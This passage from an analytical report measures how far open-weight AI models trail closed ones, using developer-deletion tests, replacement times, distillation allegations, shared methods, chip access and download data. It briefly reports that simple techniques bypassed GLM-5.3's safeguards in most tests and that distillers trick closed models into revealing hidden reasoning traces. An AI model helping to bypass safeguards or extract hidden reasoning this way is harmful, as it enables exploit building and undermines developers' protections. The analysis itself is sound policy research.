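That figure is an upper bound for these tasks, because AISI tested only two recent open-weight models. Without GLM-5.2, the public would have lost less if Kimi K2.6 or MiMo V2.5 Pro was better than V4-Pro at them, and nothing if either matched GLM-5.2.

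On AISI's main cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, so the lag was 235 days even with Z.ai included. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, which puts it more than 291 days behind. If V4-Pro is the best model left, removing Z.ai lengthens the lag on this range by more than 56 days. The increase may be much larger, since AISI names no older closed model that V4-Pro matched. But this is only one range, and an untested open-weight model might again have done better.

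Ten days later, the loss was gone because Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights. In the joint test, UK AISI / CAISI had found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 on both the range and ExploitBench, so anyone could now download a model at least as good at these tasks. If Z.ai had never existed, the public would have gotten GLM-5.2's level of cyber ability at most 41 days later, and defenders would have had that much longer to prepare for it.

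The effect of removing Z.ai is harder to interpret for GLM-5.3. Without that model, the best tested open-weight model from late August was Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, at building exploits. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February. If Kimi K3 was only as good as that February model, removing Z.ai adds about two months to the lag behind closed models. If it was slightly better, and no closed model came between the February models and Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview is also the earliest closed model to reach Kimi K3's level. The lag is then the same for both open-weight models, and removing Z.ai appears to have no effect.

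A result of zero would be misleading here because GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in Anthropic's tests, while Kimi K3 built none in the joint UK–US test. When closed models advance through many levels of ability on one day, as they did in April, two very different open-weight models can have the same lag in days. A removal test for cyber should therefore report what the remaining models can do as well as how far behind they are. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so from late August almost anyone who could run the model could use it to build some complete exploits.

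### Deleting developers from the general record

The table below shows the same test on general indices. Each row covers one day and one deletion. For the ECI, an open-weight model must score at least as high as the closed one.

| Day | Index | Deleted | Best open-weight model left | Lag before, days | Lag after, days | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | ECI 2025 | DeepSeek | Mistral Large 2 | 105 | 189 | 84 |
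| 28 May 2025 | ECI 2025 | DeepSeek | Qwen3-235B (April) | 162 | 258 | 96 |
| 1 January 2026 | ECI 2026 | DeepSeek | Qwen3-235B (July) | 260 | 260 | 0 |
| 28 May 2026 | ECI 2026 | DeepSeek | Kimi K2.6 | 191 | 191 | 0 |
| 28 May 2026 | ECI 2026 | Z.ai | Kimi K2.6 | 191 | 191 | 0 |
| 28 May 2026 | ECI 2026 | Moonshot | GLM-5.1 | 191 | 294 | 103 |
| 28 May 2026 | ECI 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | An Alibaba model | 191 | 407 | 216 |
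| 28 May 2026 | ECI 2026 | All Chinese developers | gpt-oss-120b | 191 | 482 or more | 291 or more |
| 16 June 2026 | Intelligence Index | Z.ai | DeepSeek V4 Pro or better | 103 | At most 119 | At most 16 |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | Moonshot | Amazon Ergo or better | 93 | At most 177 | At most 84 |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | All Chinese developers | Amazon Ergo | 93 | 177 | 84 |

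DeepSeek mattered mostly in late 2024 and the first half of 2025. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, the best alternative was Mistral Large 2, which scored nearly four points lower, and without DeepSeek the open-weight frontier would have been another 84 days behind closed models. In May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1, removing DeepSeek would have added 96 days to the lag. By January 2026, removing it no longer changed the lag, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 was the leader. This was because Alibaba's July 2025 model was less than a point behind, and OpenAI's o3 was the first closed model to pass both.

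Deleting DeepSeek also doesn't change the lag on 28 May 2026 if Moonshot and Z.ai have already been deleted. Deleting Moonshot lengthens the lag to 294 days, and deleting Z.ai as well lengthens it to 407. DeepSeek-V3.2 is then the leader again, but deleting DeepSeek too leaves the lag at 407 days, because Alibaba's best model still falls just short of o3.

The 103-day figure for Moonshot is much less precise than it looks. Without Moonshot, the leader is GLM-5.1 with 149.94 points, just below GPT-5, which defines the 150 mark. The lag is therefore counted from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.07 points more, the count would have started with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, where Kimi K2.6's count also starts, and removing Moonshot would have added no days to the lag. Closed developers set records a few times a year, so the lag jumps by months when an open-weight score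 passes one of those records.

Missing models cause an even larger error. The ECI calculation for 28 May leaves out Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which shared the top open-weight score of 54 on the Intelligence Index at the end of April. Deleting Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai together therefore sets the open-weight frontier back seven months on the ECI, but would have left the best open-weight score on the Intelligence Index unchanged. The seven-month estimate would be right only if no other developer had published a comparable model, and Xiaomi had already published one.

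#### How soon somebody else got there

A more robust measure does not use closed models. This measure, the replacement time, is the number of days before another developer published an open-weight model with at least the same score. It is the longest the public would have had to wait for that level if the first developer had never released its model and everyone else had kept to their release dates.

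| Model | Replaced by | Replacement time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large 2 (update) | 118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.1 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | 13 |

The median wait would have been 70 days. For DeepSeek's three releases, the wait would have been 57 to 100 days. These numbers are also upper bounds, because another open-weight model without an ECI score may have reached the same level sooner.

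Moonshot has led for most of 2026, but its rivals matched Kimi K2.5 in ten weeks and Kimi K2.6 in at most eight. At the end of July, Kimi K3's closed equivalent was GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2's was GPT-5.4, which was released 49 days before GPT-5.5. If the two indices behind those matches roughly agree, removing Moonshot then would have put the open-weight frontier about seven weeks further behind closed models.

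#### All Chinese developers at once

Removing a whole country's developers would set open-weight users back the most. On 28 May 2026, the best US open-weight model with an ECI score was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was almost ten months old and had 140.8 points. OpenAI's o3-mini had beaten that score on 31 January 2025. Without Chinese models, open-weight users would have been at least 16 months behind the frontier, compared with six months with them. The true loss was probably smaller, because Google had published Gemma 4 in April and it has no score in that table.

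American developers then started to fill the gap. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Thinking Machines, a US start-up, released its Inkling model in July. Reflection and Amazon followed in the autumn. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, so without Chinese open-weight models the lag would have been 84 days longer.

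That result had held for only two days, since the release of Ergo's weights on 1 December. Every earlier US open-weight model scored lower, so the same deletion on 30 November would have added at least about 84 days to the lag. Ergo also limits how much removing any single Chinese developer can lengthen the lag on that index. Even without Moonshot, the lag on 3 December couldn't be longer than 177 days, and it would be shorter if GLM-5.3 or MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored above Ergo.

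### What the deletion assumes

Every number above depends on rivals still releasing the same models on the same days after one leader is removed. Releases come in clusters, which gives some reason to doubt that. In April, Artificial Analysis noted that all three leading open-weight models had come out within one week. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model three days later, describing it as second only to Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

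Removing the first release could delay the second if developers hurry to answer one another, but the second would have come out anyway if several developers reached the same point at the same time. The dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a rival had a comparable model nearly ready in both months, which makes long replacement times unlikely in 2026.

The trend also suggests that the leaders were replaceable. In *On Kimi K3*, a newsletter analysis, thezvi pointed out that Kimi K3's preliminary and unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. It was also the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and thezvi thinks its size explains many of its gains. A score on the trend would be expected if several developers were moving at a similar speed and Moonshot happened to publish next. However, Moonshot's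 earlier models helped set the trend, which weakens this evidence because the line might have been lower without them.

The test removes a developer's models but not what rivals may have learned from that developer. A zero for DeepSeek in 2026 therefore means only that the best score on that day didn't depend on its own models, and its full contribution may have been larger.

Deleting a developer from the record removes every model it has published, but if a developer really stopped publishing, people would keep the copies they have. If Moonshot had decided on 5 November to publish no more weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available, and the open-weight lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days. The delay would start on the day Moonshot would otherwise have published something better and last until another developer reached that level. With the replacement times of early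 2026, each level would arrive two to ten weeks late if rivals kept their release dates, though they might change them in response to the stop.

Deleting developers one at a time can also hide how much they matter as a group. On 28 May, deleting DeepSeek alone or Z.ai alone adds no days, because Kimi K2.6 remains. Deleting Moonshot and Z.ai together adds 216 days on the ECI, because each is a backup for the other. A rule that affected only one of them would do little, but a rule from Beijing that stopped all Chinese releases would remove the backups too.

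### Meta's retreat

Meta is the only leading publisher in the record that fell back, and its case offers a partial check on these calculations. It led in 2023 and again in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind GPT-4o. Nobody published a clearly better open-weight model for the next 156 days, while closed developers moved on to reasoning models. Mistral's November update gained less than half a point. On 26 December, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by more than four points.

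Meta tried to retake the lead in April 2025 and failed. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5 on the ECI, against 136.2 for an update of DeepSeek-V3 released 12 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues write that Maverick "squashed" the momentum that DeepSeek-R1 had given open models. On the index, though, removing Meta from the record would not change the best open-weight score at any point after December 2024. Alibaba took the lead from DeepSeek in July 2025, and Moonshot and Z.ai followed in 2026.

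This gives some support to the expectation that another developer will fill a leader's place, but it doesn't cleanly test what happens when a leader stops. DeepSeek had overtaken Meta more than three months before Llama 4, so the best score no longer depended on Meta when it withdrew. If Meta had published nothing after Llama 3.1, while it was still ahead, that would be a fairer analogy for DeepSeek or Moonshot stopping. The closest case is the five months before DeepSeek-V3, when no open-weight developer made a clear advance, but the same was true of the six months between Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

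The later lags don't show whether Meta's retreat caused a lasting loss either. On the ECI, every leader since Llama 3.1 405B has trailed the frontier by more than 71 days. On Raschka's series, the lag rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for the first DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ECI lags would fit a lasting loss, but Raschka's would not. Closed developers' pace also changed over the same period, so neither series can isolate Meta's effect.

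The effect is easier to see with Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, which it released through an API only on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark 155.1 points, compared with 149.9 for GLM-5.1, the open-weight leader from the day before. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights that day, the best open-weight model would have been 62 days behind the closed frontier, counting from Claude Opus 4.6. It was actually 244 days behind.

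Open-weight users may then have waited 69 days for a model at Muse Spark's level, until GLM-5.2 on 16 June. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, and GPT-5.4 is one point above Muse Spark on the ECI. If GLM-5.2 would have scored below Muse Spark on the ECI, the wait probably ended with Kimi K3 on 27 July, after 110 days. Either way, Meta's decision to keep one strong model closed delayed open-weight access to that level by about as much as the loss of a leading Chinese developer would have in the deletions above, although Meta hadn't led open-weight AI for well over a year.

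## How capability passes from one developer to another

Deleting the leading open-weight publisher's models from the release record correctly estimates the delay its absence would cause only if its rivals learned nothing from it. Those rivals may be copying the leader, or they may each be trying to catch up with the closed developers independently. Both can produce the same lag, but losing the leader would cause a longer delay if the others copy it.

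### Copying a leader or chasing the same target

In a hypothetical example, a closed developer reaches some capability level on day 0. The first open-weight developer matches it on day 120, and an open-weight rival follows on day 180. A removal test estimates that without the first open-weight developer, open-weight models would have reached that level 60 days later. This is correct if the rival worked independently. But if the rival built on the first developer's papers and weights, and would have needed until day 260 without them, the actual delay is 140 days.

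Release dates offer some evidence about whether developers copy a leader or work in parallel to match the best closed models. Copiers need time to study the leader's model and train their own, so the leader should reach each level of capability well before they do, and the same developer should stay ahead. If developers work in parallel, several should reach a level at about the same time, and their order should change from one round of releases to the next.

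The 2026 record looks more like developers working in parallel. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho assumes for illustration that a new training run takes three months. Four of the seven replacement times on the ECI were shorter than that. The shortest, between Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was 13 days, far too short for Moonshot to study GLM-5.1 and train a new model. The lead also passed back and forth between the two companies. But a developer can add new data to a nearly finished model within weeks, so short gaps don't rule out borrowing late in training.

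In the months after DeepSeek-R1, capability seems to have spread more through copying. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some Chinese labs "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek", and that many companies needed only six months to get close to the open-weight frontier. Published recipes probably helped, though the newcomers could also use the outputs of closed models. DeepSeek also influenced decisions about publishing. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

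### Distillation from closed models

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match all the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to possible next words. If the teacher gives "therefore" a 60% chance and "so" a 30% chance, the student learns both numbers. Customers of a closed model usually see only the word it chose, so this method isn't available to them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore calls today's practice training on synthetic data. A developer sends prompts to the closed model, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them one token at a time:

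loss = −Σ log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

Training lowers the loss by making the teacher's answers more probable.

The most useful part of a model's output is often the reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer. Closed developers now tend to hide these traces, so a distiller has to trick the model into revealing them or ask it to reconstruct them. The distiller can also use the closed model to write practice tasks, clean up existing data or grade the student model's attempts.

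#### The allegations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

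In July, White House technology official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He didn't explain how the government knew, CyberScoop reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and link DeepSeek's campaigns to its V3 and R1 models.

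China's Commerce Ministry rejected the July accusation as baseless in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and said that many US companies distil Chinese models. The short interval is a reasonable argument against copying of the newest closed model, but it doesn't rule out copying of earlier ones.

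Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a week before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on either model as a teacher. The MiniMax case suggests that Moonshot could have started collecting Fable's answers within a day, so it may have added some late in training, but it could hardly have built the whole model around them in five weeks. The security firm Graphistry claims that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Timing is less of a problem for that claim, since GPT-5.5 had been out for almost eight weeks when GLM-5.2 was released. Z.ai did not respond to the claim, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

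Distillation is common among both Chinese and American developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, largely to train smaller models. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the American developer Zyphra also distils from other models, because hiring people to write the data is slow and expensive. Thinking Machines learned from Moonshot's Kimi when it built Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Distilling from an open-weight model depends on a developer having published it, but the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released.

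#### How much of the gap it may explain

In experiments on small models, the gain from training on another model's reasoning traces varies widely between tests. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training the open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training with the traces. On the harder MATH benchmark, the traces raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The untuned model scored below 1% on GSM8K, so part of the gain on that test may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

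Ho notes that in 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. He estimates that distillation could reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, which would cover much of a tenfold disadvantage but probably not all of it. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the Qwen model scored 94% on MATH, compared with 97% for R1. A smaller distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, less than half of R1's score.

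A saving in computing can be converted roughly into time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that methods shared across the industry cut the computing needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their earliest and latest periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. At that rate, a tenfold cut takes about 22 months. If distillation saves a factor of three, it is then worth

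log(3) / log(10) × 22 months ≈ 10 months

This is an upper-end estimate for today's open-weight models. It assumes that the saving applies to all of training and to every skill, and that methods still improve at the 2023–2024 rate. If methods now improve faster, the same saving equals fewer months.

Lambert's estimate is much lower. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, he says distillation might gain a developer a few months in one field, where it can use a closed model's answers to start its own data production. The main reason for the disagreement is reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and has its weights adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts uses most of the computing in this stage, and they have to come from the model in training, so a developer can't replace them with Claude's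 answers. A final run can involve tens of millions of attempts, so having a model like Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive. Beren similarly says that distilled data is mostly a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check.

Copied answers also help less on long tasks for a technical reason, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains. The student trains on situations the teacher encountered. When it makes a mistake of its own, it enters a situation that may not appear in its training data, and it hasn't learned how to recover. If it makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it finishes 72% of 32-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model practises on the consequences of its own mistakes.

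Copying should therefore help more on familiar, short questions than on long, unfamiliar work. GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's tests fit this. It scored 91.4% on the public science test GPQA Diamond, about the same as Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. But training directly for public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so these scores don't show that Z.ai distilled anything.

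The amount of data also matters. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to noticeably improve a model's later training, but judges DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. It used about four billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, so its Claude data could have mattered for a narrow skill but could hardly account for DeepSeek V4 as a whole.

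A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert says researchers have repeatedly failed to improve a leading public set of reasoning examples by replacing its old teacher, QwQ-32B, with a stronger model. Brand adds that if distillation were enough, any developer could reach the level of GLM or Kimi by training on their freely available outputs. Few have reached it. Distillation probably saves some months for a developer that already has good training software and plenty of chips, and much less time for one that doesn't.

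#### Why the outputs don't settle it

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes two ways to detect signs of copying in a model's behaviour. One compares the model's answers with those of a possible teacher model, and the other checks for contradictions in its statements about its own identity. An open-weight model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on text from Claude, but the name doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from that text.

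Word choice is similarly ambiguous. One analysis cited by Epoch AI compares the words each model uses unusually often, and suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### Published methods and architectures

When a developer publishes a method, rivals can use it without copying any outputs or weights. DeepSeek's best-known published methods include multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

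As a language model works through a text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory by compressing these numbers, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. More efficient text generation also helps in training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many attempts.

GRPO simplifies reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

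advantage = (score of the attempt − group average) / group standard deviation

In GRPO, if one attempt out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely. GRPO doesn't need the second model that an older approach uses to predict the expected score.

Moonshot and Z.ai have both used DeepSeek's designs. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, including multi-head latent attention (MLA). Z.ai built DeepSeek's sparse attention, which limits a model's attention to selected parts of a long text, into GLM-5. A removal test misses this contribution. Moonshot and Z.ai might have found other solutions, but doing so would have taken researchers' time and computing power.

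A developer can also learn from a closed rival that publishes very little. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to its performance within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, other developers produced reasoning models within months, partly because they now knew such models were possible. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and a description of its training, which helped followers far more than o1's release had.

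Shared methods help developers catch up only so far, because the closed developers read the same papers. A method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves a tenfold difference in computing unchanged. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of computing used in training. Shared and company-specific methods mattered more below the frontier, where the computing that major developers needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold. The main analysis uses a knowledge benchmark, and a repeat on a mathematics test gave similar results. The data end in March 2025, so they include few reasoning models. The study counts the use of teacher models as a company-specific method, so it can't separate distillation from better engineering.

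DeepSeek has a stronger claim to setting the pace through its published methods than through any other channel. But if it stopped publishing now, its rivals would still have its existing papers and would lose only its future methods. Moonshot and Z.ai also publish their own research.

### Reused weights and further training

Copying weights is the most direct form of reuse. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by modifying another model's weights, for example by training them further or merging them with a third model's. Using the same architecture or code doesn't count, so Kimi K2 does not derive from DeepSeek-V3 under this definition, despite their similar designs.

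Several national projects in Asia reuse Chinese weights. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it used DeepSeek V3. Abeja's Japanese model and Singapore's Sea-Lion both build on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese government helped fund the Rakuten and Abeja models.

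The Rakuten case shows why researchers want ways to check a model's ancestry. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't document a parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The paper's tool downloads a sample of a model's weights and compares it with known base models. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) addresses the harder problem of telling a descendant from a model that merely behaves like the parent. Its method removes the structure that similar models develop even when unrelated, then compares what is left. On GPT-2 and other small models, it scored every modified descendant higher than every independent or distilled model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a more recent method that uses the probabilities a model gives to chosen texts, so it doesn't need the weights.

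These tools trace the channel that has the least effect on the best open-weight score. None of the three Asian models appears in the record of leaders, and their publishers mostly wanted a model suited to their own languages and markets. This kind of reuse depends on open publishers but not on any particular one, since a project that loses access to new DeepSeek models can switch to Qwen or keep using the weights it has.

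#### GLM-5.3 on an old base

Further training can add much more ability than these examples suggest. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with roughly 700 billion parameters, and that Z.ai credits all the gains to more reinforcement learning and new synthetic training environments. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. The improvement in exploit building therefore didn't require repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

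In April, before GLM-5.3 existed, Lambert suggested how this might happen. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed that a model could learn most of the skills behind Mythos by becoming extremely good at coding. Developers have plenty of public code to train on, but not comparable material in medicine or law, and a computer can check whether a program or an exploit works. He expected open-weight models to stay fairly close to the frontier in such fields while falling behind more generally.

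GLM-5.3 supports the idea, though the account of its training comes from Z.ai. The three US agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation, and GLM-5.3's later training may have included answers from closed models. Even if it did, Z.ai would have needed its own environments and a large number of attempts.

Z.ai needed no other open publisher to use this channel, but any other developer would start from Z.ai's weights. If Z.ai had stopped publishing after GLM-5.2, another developer could have downloaded that model and tried the same kind of training, although few have both the chips and the experience. The removal test does not account for this possibility, so it may overstate how long the public would have waited for GLM-5.3's abilities.

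### People, data and chips

There is little documented evidence that staff moves set the pace. Researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, which has less computing power, but researchers also move the other way. Epoch AI notes that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. On balance, salaries draw people towards the closed developers. Open-weight developers gain when they hire someone who knows a closed lab's methods, but nobody has shown how much time that saved on a particular model.

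Bought data may matter more. Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in the spring and were surprised by how little outside data the developers seemed to use. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new companies in China that sell it. Brand points out that a developer may pay less for the same training environments by buying them later than the closed labs did. This would help several followers at once without any of them copying another.

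Access to chips could have a similar effect on all the Chinese developers. Lambert and Brand believe that these developers sharply increased their use of restricted chips, including chips in countries such as Malaysia, in the six to nine months before July 2026. They also mention a model that Meituan says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese developers serve fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their chips free for training.

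The American government has also made specific accusations about access to chips. Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department is formally investigating whether Chinese companies use advanced American chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). In November, Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to such chips.

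The estimates by Mertens and colleagues indicate how much a shortage of computing power could lower a model's performance. If a model scores 50% on their main benchmark, a model from the same developer and period with a tenth of the computing power should score about 31%. Better chip access for several Chinese companies in the same months would help explain why their releases cluster. That access depends on governments, chip makers and cloud companies, and neither the leading open publisher nor the closed labs control it.

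### How far the closed developers set the pace

Closed developers determine when most new targets appear. In the history by Cloutier and colleagues, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each caught up after a closed lab had pulled ahead. This series of different companies catching up is more consistent with developers pursuing the same targets in parallel than with dependence on one open publisher, although DeepSeek's methods helped the companies that came after it.

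Cyber skills can help show whether open-weight developers are following the closed labs' example or training on their models' outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at exploit building. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few useful exploits. But a month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete exploits and came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on this skill, after a lag typical of open-weight models in 2026. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, so very few people could have collected its exploits to train on. Z.ai may have bypassed the filters on some other closed model, but the simpler explanation is that it trained GLM-5.3 on its own environments.

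For this skill, seeing that a closed model could do it was probably enough for other developers to follow. They learn from such a demonstration which problems are worth the money, and they avoid some failed experiments. A Moonshot engineer gave Lambert a similar explanation for Chinese developers' lower costs, saying that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. If the closed developers slowed down, open-weight models would probably narrow the gap for a while and then slow down too, because their developers would have to find the next advance themselves.

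The closed labs have less control over how long the lag lasts. They can hide reasoning traces, close accounts and restrict their best models, but they can't stop rivals from training on public code or using published methods. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese developers, especially the independent ones, because the large technology companies have data from their own products. Moonshot and Z.ai, which between them held the open-weight lead for most of 2026, are both independent. Blocking distillation could therefore lengthen the lag for a time, even if every open-weight developer kept publishing.

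## Downloads and usage: whose models spread furthest

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities only if people run the model, and the most-used models come from different developers than the highest-scoring ones. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded open-weight family, and by autumn DeepSeek's models drew the most traffic on OpenRouter. Moonshot and Z.ai had most of the highest open-weight scores.

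### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, published in November 2025, analysed Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The data cover 851,000 models, which are fewer than half of the models on the site but account for 97.6% of downloads.

Raw download counts include many downloads that no person requested. For example, automatic tests of vLLM, a program for serving models, download an old model called OPT-125M each time they run. The researchers therefore count at most one download per user, model and day, and their main analysis includes only downloads of models less than a year old.

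Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share fell when large numbers of volunteers began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads of new models and Qwen 4.6%. Chinese organisations had 17.1% and American ones 15.8%, but unaffiliated users and international online groups had more than half.

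The top developer that year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, although it doesn't train its own models. It repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. A download of its copy of a DeepSeek model counts towards lmstudio-community's share, so the ranking understates how far the original developers' models have spread.

National shares also depend on whether analysts count unaffiliated users and international groups. Hugging Face (2026) puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the past year, more than twice the 17.1% above. Leaving out both groups raises the 17.1% to about 40%, which may explain most of the difference.

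### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how far a few developers dominate. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If three developers have 60%, 30% and 10% of downloads, the HHI is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Three equal developers would give 0.33, and a monopoly would give 1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same HHI, which is about 2.2 here.

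*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that concentration was highest at the start of the period, fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025. On the only reading that fits the market shares, the HHI for 2021 was around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. The shares of the ten largest developers in the year to August 2025 imply an HHI of about 0.05, the same as for 20 developers of equal size.

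The study also uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every model has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one model has nearly all of them. Thousands of models that nobody uses push the Gini coefficient up but hardly affect the HHI. In 2026, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face had 99.2% of the downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.97 even if no single developer dominates, so the HHI is better for judging dependence on one publisher.

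### Qwen's lead in 2026

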